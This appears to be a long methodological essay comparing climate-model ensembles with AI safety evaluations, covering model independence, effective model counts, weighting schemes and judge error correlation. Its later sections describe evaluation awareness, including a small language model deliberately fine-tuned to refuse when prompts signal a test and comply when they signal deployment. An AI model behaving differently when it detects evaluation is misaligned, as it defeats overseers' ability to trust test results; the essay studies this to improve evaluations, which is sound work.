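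Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, asked whether climate scientists had examined what makes models independent. In a rough survey of six leading journals since 1990, they found 118 articles that used agreement between models as a reason for confidence, but no discussion of how much models must differ, or in what ways, before their agreement counts as confirmation. They note that nobody is surprised when two very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide.

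The history of climate models gave reason to doubt that they were independent. Four groups were building realistic global models by the 1960s, and later groups often started from a version of someone else's model because writing a new one was slow and expensive. Two of the models in AR4 were older and newer versions of one from Britain's Hadley Centre, and two Canadian entries differed only in resolution.

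Researchers can also make an ensemble less diverse by selecting models for a task. One team started with 22 models and kept the six that best reproduced twentieth-century monsoon rainfall in South Asia. All six projected a wetter monsoon. Another team kept six models that best reproduced Arctic sea ice, and only one model was in both sets. Pirtle and colleagues suspect that the models in each set shared something that suited them to the task, and ask how anyone could then treat them as independent.

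Models may share a component because it is correct, as with the conservation of energy. Pirtle and colleagues object that a reader who knows only that six models agree can't tell a shared truth from a shared mistake. They don't claim that these projections are wrong, and they offer no measure of independence.

### When does agreement raise confidence?

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined what conditions agreement among models must meet to support a projection. She considered only hypotheses that scientists don't already think very likely or very unlikely, such as a figure for regional climate change over several decades.

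A hypothesis that every model in an ensemble agrees on is probably true if at least one of the models nearly always gets such questions right, even if nobody knows which one. Scientists would need a record of past successes on similar questions to know that the ensemble includes such a model, and they have no such record for the climate of the late twenty-first century.

A weaker claim is that agreement should make scientists more confident in a hypothesis. That follows if the models are more likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true than when it is false. Parker doubts that anyone has shown this, because the models all leave out some processes and simplify others in the same way.

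Agreement might also make the evidence more secure, so that it survives if one assumption turns out to be false. A new model adds security if its assumptions could still hold when one of the old model's assumptions fails. If both models rely on the same doubtful assumption, both lose support if it is false.

Parker concludes that agreement among the climate models of the time does not justify any of these inferences for the hypotheses she considers. She does not doubt that the world will keep warming, because basic physics, observations and simpler models also support that expectation.

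Dethier replies in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement needs much less independence than this to count as evidence. Agreement has some value unless the models are at least as likely to agree on a falsehood as on the truth. A shared flaw is rarely a reason to think they are, though it is a good reason to widen the margin of error around their results.

Dethier's argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a set of models that all support the hypothesis:

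joint ratio = dependence factor × product of the models' individual ratios

The dependence factor is 1 for independent models. It falls below 1 when a shared error would explain the models' agreement better than the hypothesis being true would.

In Dethier's example, ten models each have a ratio of only 1.5, and a shared error explains their agreement five times as well as the truth does. The joint ratio is 1/5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 11.5. Someone who thought the hypothesis 50% likely should now think it 92% likely. With independent models the figure would be 98%, so even this much dependence lowers confidence only slightly. However, the result depends heavily on the factor of five, and Dethier admits that the numbers are arbitrary.

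Parker says that the models' value as evidence on these questions is largely unknown, which could be a reason to suspend judgement, but she doesn't claim that they point away from the truth. Dethier thinks that a reasonable person may suspend judgement but doesn't have to, because modellers test their models extensively against observations. He adds that climate models' wrong predictions tend to be wrong in different ways, so false results usually come with a wide spread.

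According to Dethier, agreement also can't help anyone choose between two ranges when every model's estimate falls within both. For example, if every estimate of how much the Earth would warm from a doubling of carbon dioxide lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, then every estimate also lies between 1°C and 5°C. Dethier argues that most open questions in climate science are about which range to prefer, while agreement is suited to yes-or-no questions, such as whether warming makes hurricanes stronger.

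If ten model variants all have harmful-response rates below 2%, they also agree on "below 3%" and "below 5%". Their agreement helps to show whether the rate is below 2% if the evaluator set that limit in advance, but an evaluator who picks a limit after seeing the rates can always find one that every variant meets.

Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, puts less weight on matching results. In *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015), she looks for a causal structure that the models share, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, and for varied evidence that supports the models' other assumptions. If scientists want to confirm that structure, it isn't a defect that all the models contain it. But good evidence for a mechanism can leave the size of its effect uncertain. On Dethier's reading, even Lloyd accepts that agreement between models doesn't confirm hypotheses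 about the future.

The experiment by Chu and colleagues is closer to Lloyd's pattern than to a count of agreeing models. They intervened on the components that seemed to trigger refusals, so their result is evidence that the models share a mechanism, not only that all six became safer. It doesn't show how safe a seventh model would become.

### The effective number of models

The cost of dependence can be calculated if the models' errors have a known correlation. Suppose that N models estimate the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean, which is the square of the earlier formula for regional averages of rainfall:

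variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If M models were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ² / M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the effective number of models, the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For twenty models with a correlation of 0.3, M is 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
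|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Averaging results across models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the errors they share. The effective number of independent models therefore can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If ρ is 0.3, going from twenty models to a hundred raises the effective number only from about 3.0 to 3.3.

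The formula also gives a rough check on Dethier's example. Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones. If each independent model multiplies the odds by 1.5, the ten together multiply them by about 3. Confidence then rises from 50% to 75%, which supports Dethier's claim that it still increases but is far below 92%. The disagreement with Parker over whether agreement is "significant" evidence therefore depends largely on how correlated the errors are.

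Dependence makes a count of signs even less reliable. Suppose an intervention has no effect on average over all model families, but each family has its own probability that a variant improves, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Whether one variant improves then has a correlation of 1/3 with whether another variant of the same family does. In a test of ten variants from one family, every count from 0 to 10 improvements is equally likely. Six of the eleven counts (0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10) meet the 80% threshold, so the chance of agreement is 55%, compared with 10.9% for independent variants. With twenty variants, the chance is 48%, compared with 1.2% for independent variants. The agreement may be real for that family, but it is weak evidence about other families.

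An evaluator has to calculate ρ from the models' errors, not their answers, because two perfect models would always agree without sharing any errors. Finding errors requires knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator can measure ρ for a judge model if people have labelled some of the answers, but can't measure it for predictions of rainfall in 2090.

The effective number of observations also depends on the claim. Twenty answers sampled with different seeds count as twenty observations of how one model responds to one request, but as only one observation of language models in general, because they all come from the same model.

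### One model, one vote

Climate scientists call the practice of giving every model equal weight "model democracy". Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that it assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and distributed around reality, and that their range represents the real uncertainty. They think none of these assumptions strictly holds. Models share code, some simulate today's climate much worse than others, and all of them may lack the same process.

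They propose to give each model i a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, so the numerator is smaller for a model that simulates the present badly. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sum covers every other model j. If a model has no close relatives, these distances are large and the denominator is about 1. If two models are identical, the distance between them is 0, the denominator is 2 and each gets half the weight, so adding a copy of a model doesn't increase its total weight. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how sharply weight falls with poor performance and how close two models must be to count as similar.

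Knutti and colleagues tried the weighting scheme on Arctic sea ice, where equal weights are hard to justify because some models simulate almost no September ice today and others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now. The unweighted ensemble was inconclusive, but the weighted one indicated nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100 under a moderate emissions scenario, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

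To test the method, they treated each model in turn as the truth and predicted its future from the others. They chose the smallest σ_D for which the predicted 5–95% ranges contained about 90% of the outcomes, which was 0.37. Part of the method's apparent skill came from using near-copies of a model to predict it. When they kept only one model per institution, σ_D rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges for the future about 20% wider.

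Weighting matters for safety results too. Suppose that in the earlier example of ten variants, the nine that improved come from one base model, and variant 10, which got worse by 4 points, comes from another. Giving each base model half the weight moves the mean change from −2.85 points to +0.2. Suppose also that the variants' deviations from the overall effect have a correlation of 0.9 within a family and none between families. The equally weighted mean is then as precise as an average over 1.3 independent models, and the family-weighted mean as precise as one over 2.1, so giving the nine related variants less weight makes the estimate more precise. But variant 10 alone now has half the weight, and a sensible evaluator would test more variants of the second base model before relying on either mean.

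Large sets of runs from a single model create the same imbalance in climate science. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of weighting schemes suitable for incorporating large ensembles*, combined 88 runs from an existing multi-model ensemble with 200 runs from just three models. If every run counts equally, those three models make up 69% of the ensemble. They dominated its estimate of uncertainty, and weighting runs only by performance didn't fix this.

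Merrifield and colleagues compared several ways to limit the three models' influence on projections of European warming. When they divided one vote among all the runs of the same model, those models' large sets of runs contributed less than 10% of the total weight. When they divided it among all the models from one institution or line of development, the share rose slightly but stayed below 20%. It rose further when they judged similarity by nine measures of regional climate in the output, because two runs of one model could differ as much as runs of two different models. Another set of measures based on long-term averages of temperature and air pressure over much larger areas identified runs of the same model much more reliably.

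The weights therefore depend on what researchers choose to measure, which is a serious objection to weighting. Knutti and colleagues accept that this choice is partly subjective, and that a measure based on model output could lower the weights of two independent models because both come close to the truth. Critics add that nobody knows how a model's skill at simulating the present relates to its skill at projecting the future, and that a result that depends on a few heavily weighted models may be overconfident.

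Knutti and colleagues respond that model democracy, which gives every model equal weight, is also a choice of weights. They recommend asking which models are adequate for a particular projection instead of which model is best. They also want researchers to publish the unweighted result beside the weighted one and show how the result changes with other measures. If the conclusion depends on the measure, they take that as a sign that the weighting is too aggressive.

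If language models are grouped by single sampled answers, two runs of the same model could look like two unrelated models, because single answers are so noisy. Merrifield and colleagues had the same kind of problem with regional climate. It would be better to compare rates over many answers.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Since 2025, several groups have measured how far language models share errors. None of the following results comes from a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, so the numbers may not carry over to safety evaluations. Three of the groups studied panels of judge models and calculated an effective number with the formula above:

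| Source | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges. In the main experiment, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models' majority vote was right for 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, while the best single judge was right for 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right for about 94%.

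Some pairs are hard, so judges could get the same ones wrong without sharing a flaw. Kohli checked this by grouping the pairs by how much people had disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. It could explain more than that, because the sentences that confuse people may not be the ones that confuse language models.

Kohli's data also bear on the dispute between Parker and Dethier, because the judges' answers can be checked against human labels, and climate scientists have no equivalent check. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right about 290 of them, or 90.9%. Unanimity was a much better sign of accuracy than an ordinary majority, as Dethier would predict. But nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. No judge was right on 51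 of the 1,000 pairs, so Parker's condition that at least one member is right failed about 5% of the time.

*SynthAVE*, which concerns product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those levels, 21 judges from one family would count as 1.8 independent judges, and 21 from different families as only 2.7. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than each of its members, which wasn't clear for Kohli's panel, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number is low.

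The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also still shared errors despite differences in model family, prompt style and training seed. They picked the better answer in each pair. A panel of ten that judges 100 pairs produces 1,000 votes, but a statistical test that treats those votes as independent gives an error bar that is too narrow. The paper's alternative is to treat each pair as one observation, however many judges voted on it.

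The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared pairs of models rather than panels. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the right one.

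Sharing a company or base architecture explained only part of the agreement between models. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Pairs of otherwise unrelated models with average accuracy still agreed on errors about 40% of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. If that pattern continues, an evaluator who picks the best models from several companies may get less variety than expected. Dethier's point that climate models tend to be wrong in different ways is also weaker when applied to language models, because they share so many errors.

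*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has the highest correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. These figures are inflated because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of the events happened and two models made unrelated, uninformative forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80, because neither model foresaw the outcomes. According to the paper, some answers may also have been in the training data. High correlations like these can't alone show that the models reason alike.

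*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) provides some evidence against large groups of models having their own shared errors. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if some models lacked the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern was left, which he traced to two pairs of near-duplicate models and the same small model. His method compares questions by how models differ on them, so it can't detect a mistake that all 24 models make, and the result is compatible with errors common to nearly all models.

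Ali also found that a shared seed can make one model's errors dependent on each other. The errors showed a pattern when all the questions in one pass through the benchmark had the same seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but no detectable pattern when the model answered each question with independent draws. An evaluator who reuses one seed for 400 requests may therefore have fewer than 400 independent observations.

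### Shared weights, teachers and judges

Variants with the same base weights are the most closely related. The five models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned from one Llama model with different seeds can show whether a result holds for that base model and recipe. They are poor evidence about other base models, however closely they agree. Models with separate weights may still have learned from much of the same public text. Developers also train models on another model's answers (distillation), and the new model can pick up the other's mistakes even if the two have different designs and developers.

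Published family trees don't show all of these connections. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although they knew of no public statement linking the two. An evaluator who groups models by developer would count these two as independent. It is safer to also compare the models' errors on labelled items.

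Using the same judge makes measurement errors correlated even across unrelated models. Suppose the judge's error shifts every model's measured rate by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each model's own measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.5, so any number of models provides no more evidence than two models with independent errors of the same total size. Models that behave better whenever they recognise a test would produce a similar shared error.

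The judge can also share errors with the model under test. Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge model's answers and found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for some models from the judge's own company. The equivalent in a safety test would be a judge that misses the same kinds of harm as related models do. A second judge from the same family would probably give the same verdict.

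A shared judge's errors matter less when a claim compares two models, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. But as Zhang's results showed, rewording the judge's instructions can change one model's rate far more than another's.

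## How does variation in AI evaluations differ from spread in a climate ensemble?

*Assembling ensembling* (Bleichrodt, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) compared how disciplines use the word "ensemble" and found that the uses differ in what researchers combine, how they combine it and what they produce. Epidemic forecasters usually mean several models whose predictions they combine into one forecast. People who work with large amounts of data may mean many sources merged into one data set.

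The most important difference is the end product. The COVID-19 hub produced a forecast, and the IPCC's maps show an average change, marked to indicate how far to trust it. A safety evaluator who reruns a test usually wants to know whether a claim about existing models holds. Evidence that merged forecasts are more accurate doesn't show that a model is safe when five seeds give the same result.

Climate science uses several kinds of ensemble. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, review current practice for users of CMIP, the international project that collects runs from more than 84 climate models. Besides initial-condition and multi-model ensembles, they describe perturbed-parameter ensembles, in which researchers vary chosen physical settings in one model. They also separate three sources of uncertainty: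 unknown future emissions, the chaotic behavior of the climate, and imperfections in the models.

### Term by term

| In an AI evaluation | Nearest counterpart in climate science | How well the pairing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seeds | Initial conditions of one model | Well, for how the variation arises |
| Training seeds | Parameter settings of one model | Partly |
| Model variants | Different climate models | Well for shared ancestry, badly for what they represent |
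| Prompt variants | Emissions scenarios or parameter settings | Loosely |
| Judges | Different climate models | Well |

Changing a language model's sampling seed, like changing a climate model's initial conditions, makes the same system produce different outcomes, and in both cases a small early difference can grow. But a language model's developer can set the amount of randomness through the sampling temperature, while a climate modeller has no comparable setting for chaos. If people will use the language model at a higher temperature, an evaluator who lowers it to get steadier results is no longer testing the system they will use.

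Fine-tuning a model with five different training seeds produces five models with different weights, so they are more like a perturbed-parameter ensemble than five runs of one model. The resemblance is only partial, because climate modellers choose which settings to vary, while a training seed changes the weights at random.

Model variants are related to one another, as climate models are, and researchers in both fields work with whatever models are available. Katzenberger and colleagues call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" for that reason. Climate modellers also adjust their models to match observations that other researchers then use to evaluate them. The same problem arises when developers train models to refuse the kinds of request found in a public benchmark, since several models may do well on it because their developers all trained for it.

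Prompt variants have no single counterpart in a climate ensemble. A prompt resembles an emissions scenario because both are outside conditions that people choose. A scenario with higher emissions should produce more warming, so that difference doesn't show a lack of robustness. The same applies when an evaluation moves from requests about copyright to requests about weapons. A paraphrase should preserve the meaning of the request, so it is closer to a change in a climate model parameter for which several values are defensible.

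Judges are the part of an AI evaluation that best matches a multi-model climate ensemble. When several judges read the same answer, each gives an imperfect estimate of whether it is harmful by a stated definition, just as each climate model gives an imperfect estimate of the same planet's climate. The effective number of models therefore applies to a panel of judges with little adjustment, but applying it to the models under test requires more care.

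### The model under test is the target

If nineteen climate models project a wetter region and one projects a drier region, they can't all be right, because the region will have only one future. Climate scientists therefore have to ask whether the odd model is wrong. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, the IPCC discarded two models in its third assessment report because they projected extreme warming. Katzenberger and colleagues consider exclusion most justified when a model is known to be deeply flawed, since an outlier may otherwise represent a rare but possible outcome.

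In the earlier example of ten variants, nine gave fewer harmful answers after extra refusal training and variant 10 gave more. All ten results can be right because each measures a different variant, so variant 10's result isn't a poor estimate of the other nine. If a company serves variant 10 to its customers, they don't benefit from the improvement in the others.

A claim about a named model should therefore be judged only on that model's results. An 80% rule would call the improvement robust, even though the claim would be false for everyone who uses variant 10. A developer who wants to claim that every released variant became safer needs each variant to pass its own test. Climate scientists sometimes have good reason to give less weight to outliers, but doing so here would hide variant 10's result, which is the most important one.

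Other claims, such as "This training method makes models safer", are closer to the climate case because they concern a wider population of models, of which the ten variants are a sample. Agreement in sign among the variants is informative about such a claim, provided that the evaluator allows for how closely the variants are related. Variant 10 is still evidence that the method sometimes backfires.

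The analogy is closest when the evaluator can't test the target model and has to use stand-ins, such as an earlier checkpoint or smaller open models. The stand-ins are then imperfect estimates of one target, and they may all share the same error. This applies to anyone who uses Larsen's results to predict how a frontier model will behave.

### Users meet the noise

A given level of greenhouse gases allows many sequences of weather, but the world will experience only one. The variation among these sequences, called internal variability, obscures the effect of the gases, so researchers studying that effect average it out. Katzenberger and colleagues call averaging all the runs of each model before combining models good practice. They add that this suits questions about long-term averages but is wrong for extremes, because the information about extremes is in the individual runs.

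Safety questions are mostly of the second kind. A deployed model samples a new answer for each request, from the same distribution the evaluator sampled if the settings are the same. If it answers a certain type of request harmfully 1% of the time and receives a million such requests, it will give about 10,000 harmful answers, which the safe answers don't offset.

Evaluators should distinguish the randomness of a model's answers from the error in the measured rate, because more testing reduces only the error. The distinction matters for any rule that tests whether a change is larger than noise. AR6's threshold γ comes from the natural variation between 20-year periods, which a longer control run would estimate more precisely but not reduce. In an AI evaluation, the obvious measure of noise is the standard error, which falls as the evaluator collects more answers.

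If two versions of a model have true harmful-response rates of 5% and 5.5%, an evaluator with 1,000 independent answers from each will usually find no significant change, because the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point. With 100,000 answers from each, the standard error is about 0.1 points, so the same half-point difference is five standard errors. The result under a two-stage rule could change from "no change" to "robust signal" just because the evaluator collected more answers. An evaluator who borrows the rule therefore has to state beforehand the smallest difference that matters.

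AI evaluations are still much easier to repeat than climate simulations, which is a great advantage. The standard low-resolution version of the German climate model MPI-ESM1.2 simulates between 45 and 85 years per day, so simulating a century takes a day or two on a supercomputer, and finer models can take weeks. Many groups contribute a single run to CMIP for some experiments, whereas Larsen collected tens of thousands of answers for one paper. Evaluators can usually measure the noise directly when answers are short, but this is harder when a model works on one task for hours.

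### Somebody chooses the prompt

Climate scientists can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so they run their models under several scenarios and usually report the results separately. The world will follow only one emissions path, and a climate model's poor performance on a path gives nobody a reason to choose it. AI models, however, receive many differently worded prompts at the same time, and some users look for wordings that make a model behave unsafely.

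The share of wordings that get a safe answer therefore doesn't determine how often people will get one. Suppose a model refuses nine paraphrases of a request and always complies with the tenth, so the evaluator reports a result of 90%. If one user in a thousand writes the tenth, ordinary users will get a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. If half of them write it, the figure is 50%. An attacker who has found it can use it every time.

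Perturbed-parameter ensembles share part of this weakness because a modeller chooses which settings to vary, but no opponent then searches through those settings. Such a search can change results substantially. Some of Chu and colleagues' edited models lost much of their gain once the attack could adapt to them.

An average over prompt wordings needs weights based on how people write. No set of weights can support a claim about attackers, because the attacker chooses the next prompt. The evaluator instead has to search for a prompt that works and report how much effort the search took.

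### Results that deployment can check

Researchers can't verify projections of future climate, as the IPCC's *The Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (2007) acknowledges. They compare the models with past climate instead, but Katzenberger and colleagues cite work showing that how well a model reproduces past climate correlates only weakly with the size of the change it projects.

A developer can start comparing a safety evaluation with real use soon after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, separates two aims of evaluation before release: stress-testing a model in situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic, and finding out how the model will misbehave, and how often, once people use it. It argues that simulated deployment serves the second aim better than traditional tests, partly because a test suite may miss many of the uses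 that lead to misbehaviour.

Unlike climate scientists, AI evaluators can choose an agreement threshold by checking claims against results in deployment. A developer could record each claim that one version is safer than another, along with the share of seeds, wordings and judges that supported it, and then check the claim against real conversations. If claims with 80% support held up about as often as claims with 95% support, the stricter threshold would add little. If the claims with 80% support failed much more often, that threshold would be too low.

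Deployment is still an imperfect check. Someone has to label the conversations, and a judge that misses a kind of harm in the test will probably miss it in the logs. Users also change what they ask, and outsiders seldom see the data. Waiting to see whether a model causes the worst harms is unacceptable, and even for lesser harms the evidence arrives after the decision to release, though it can improve the rule for the next model.

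### An error that every run can share

Climate models share errors too, but measuring rainfall doesn't change how it falls. A language model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, and those signs can remain when evaluators change the seed or paraphrase the prompt. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test.

The resulting error could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test result is a cautious estimate.

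Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out the problem formally. Suppose that two possible models, θ and θ′, behave identically in every situation that a test can produce and differently in some others. Any set of test results D then has the same probability under both:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

No scoring method can show which of the two the evaluator tested, and more results from the same kind of test don't help. This nearly restates the assumption, and it would hold for any finite test of any system. Evaluation awareness makes it a practical worry, because a model that can tell when it is being tested can behave differently in deployment. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless.

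A simulation shows how complete the failure can be. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has visible guardrails, but in deployment half of the layouts have none. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

| Agent | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
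|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava if it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro built the second agent to behave this way, so the figures show only that such a case is possible. But the agent would have passed any check based on spread or agreement, because nearly all of its 100,000 runs gave the same result.

Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt indicated an evaluation and "comply" when it indicated deployment. With the system prompts from training, the model output the intended label every time, even for requests that weren't in its training data. An evaluator who used only the evaluation prompt would have recorded a refusal every time.

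Rewording the system prompts disrupted this behaviour. Across 2,880 cases, half meant to signal evaluation and half deployment, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9%, mostly because it stopped producing valid labels. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that the learned behaviour depends on surface wording. More worryingly for evaluators, the model output "comply" only once, so someone who tested it with these paraphrases would have had almost no chance of discovering what it did under the original deployment prompt. The results would have been consistent across paraphrases and still missed the behaviour. The experiment used a tiny set of possible outputs and deliberate training, and it can't show how often ordinary models behave like this.

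### How well can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell evaluations from deployment when asked. A model reads each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and answers up to five questions about where it came from. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5.

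The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested always did best, so models released since may do better. On a subset of the benchmarks, the leading models from the three companies gave average scores above 0.83. Adding another model family to an evaluation is therefore unlikely to remove this source of error.

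These models also treat real conversations as possible tests. In a separate experiment with two questions, conversations from real use got an average score of about 0.5. The measurement also depends on choices like those made in safety testing. Using the same questions for every model, rather than questions selected for each one, lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, and which model wrote the deployment transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores.

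Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between a test and deployment:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any type of answer, and I is the amount of information the model's input carries about which setting it is in, measured in nats (natural-log units). If the only information is a yes-or-no guess that is right 60% of the time in both settings, I is about 0.02 and V can't exceed 20 percentage points. At 80%, I is about 0.19 and the limit is 62 points. An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to roughly 81% correct guesses if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. So the better models could in principle behave very differently in a test, although Li and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

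Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between each model's activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) on prompts about talking to a real user and on matching prompts about talking to an evaluator. They then used that difference to separate real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, the AUROC was above 0.7 for at least one layer.

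The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to the honesty questions from each model, and for every model a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers. The remarks that did appear were not reliably on the prompts that looked most like tests in the models' internals. These results support NAAIMES's caution that a model may have noticed a test even if it doesn't say so.

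The internal signal may partly reflect format, since benchmark questions look different from ordinary chats even if nothing in the model represents "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines that objection in open models and reports that the signals persist when the prompts are rewritten. It also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the aspect of awareness being measured.

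There is some evidence that awareness of being evaluated changes models' behaviour, though less than there is that models have this awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

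Raising the agreement threshold does not solve this problem. An evaluator has to vary the cues that reveal a test as deliberately as the seeds, for example by using material from real conversations, and report separately how well the model can still recognise the test. This is difficult, as Li and colleagues found when they tested a method that removes the end of a real conversation and has another model rewrite it. The original model's style still affected the scores after the method had replaced up to nine messages.

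### Separating noise from disagreement

Despite these differences, evaluators of climate models and language models both have to work out whether two results differ by chance or because the systems differ. Climate scientists have a well-developed method for this. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *More accurate quantification of model-to-model agreement* describes a 2021 study by Maher, Power and Marotzke that used six climate models, running each one many times from different starting states. The average of a model's runs shows its response to greenhouse gases, and the spread around that average shows its internal variability. Comparing the six averages then shows how much the models themselves differ.

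Differences between the models caused most of the uncertainty in long-term projections of average temperature and rainfall. Outside the tropics, chance generally contributed more than model differences to uncertainty about how much temperature and rainfall vary over time. The study also separated agreement on the direction of change from agreement on its size. All six models showed warming over land under a scenario with strong emissions, but their projections for Europe differed by up to 4°C.

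A safety evaluator can copy this design by running every model variant with many seeds. Suppose four models each answer 100 requests and give 2, 4, 5 and 9 harmful answers. If all four had the same true rate and the answers were independent, chance would produce differences at least this large about 14% of the time. With the same percentages but 1,000 answers per model, chance would almost never produce differences this large. Tebaldi and colleagues tried AR4's rule on repeated runs of one model for the same purpose.

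The Max Planck Institute explains that differences between climate models may shrink as the models improve, while the spread due to internal variability will remain. Safety evaluations are nearly the reverse, because collecting more answers will reduce the noise in each measured rate, but the differences between variants will remain, since the variants really do behave differently.

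## How many runs are enough, and can they show that a behaviour is absent?

An evaluator who can do 600 runs has to decide how many model variants, wordings and seeds to spread them over. That choice can matter more than the total number of runs, because extra seeds reduce only the noise that comes from seeds.

### Where to spend the runs

Suppose that a test covers M model variants and P prompt variants, with S seeds for each pairing of the two. Each run is one pass through a short list of requests and gives one harmful-response rate. That rate can differ from the overall average for four reasons. The variant may be safer or less safe than most, the wording may draw more or fewer harmful answers, this variant may react unusually to this wording (an interaction), and the seed adds chance. If these effects are independent random draws with standard deviations σ_M, σ_P, σ_MP and σ_S, the average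 over all the runs has this variance:

variance = σ_M² / M + σ_P² / P + σ_MP² / (M × P) + σ_S² / (M × P × S)

The standard error of the average is the square root of this sum. S appears only in the last term, so adding seeds can't reduce the other terms.

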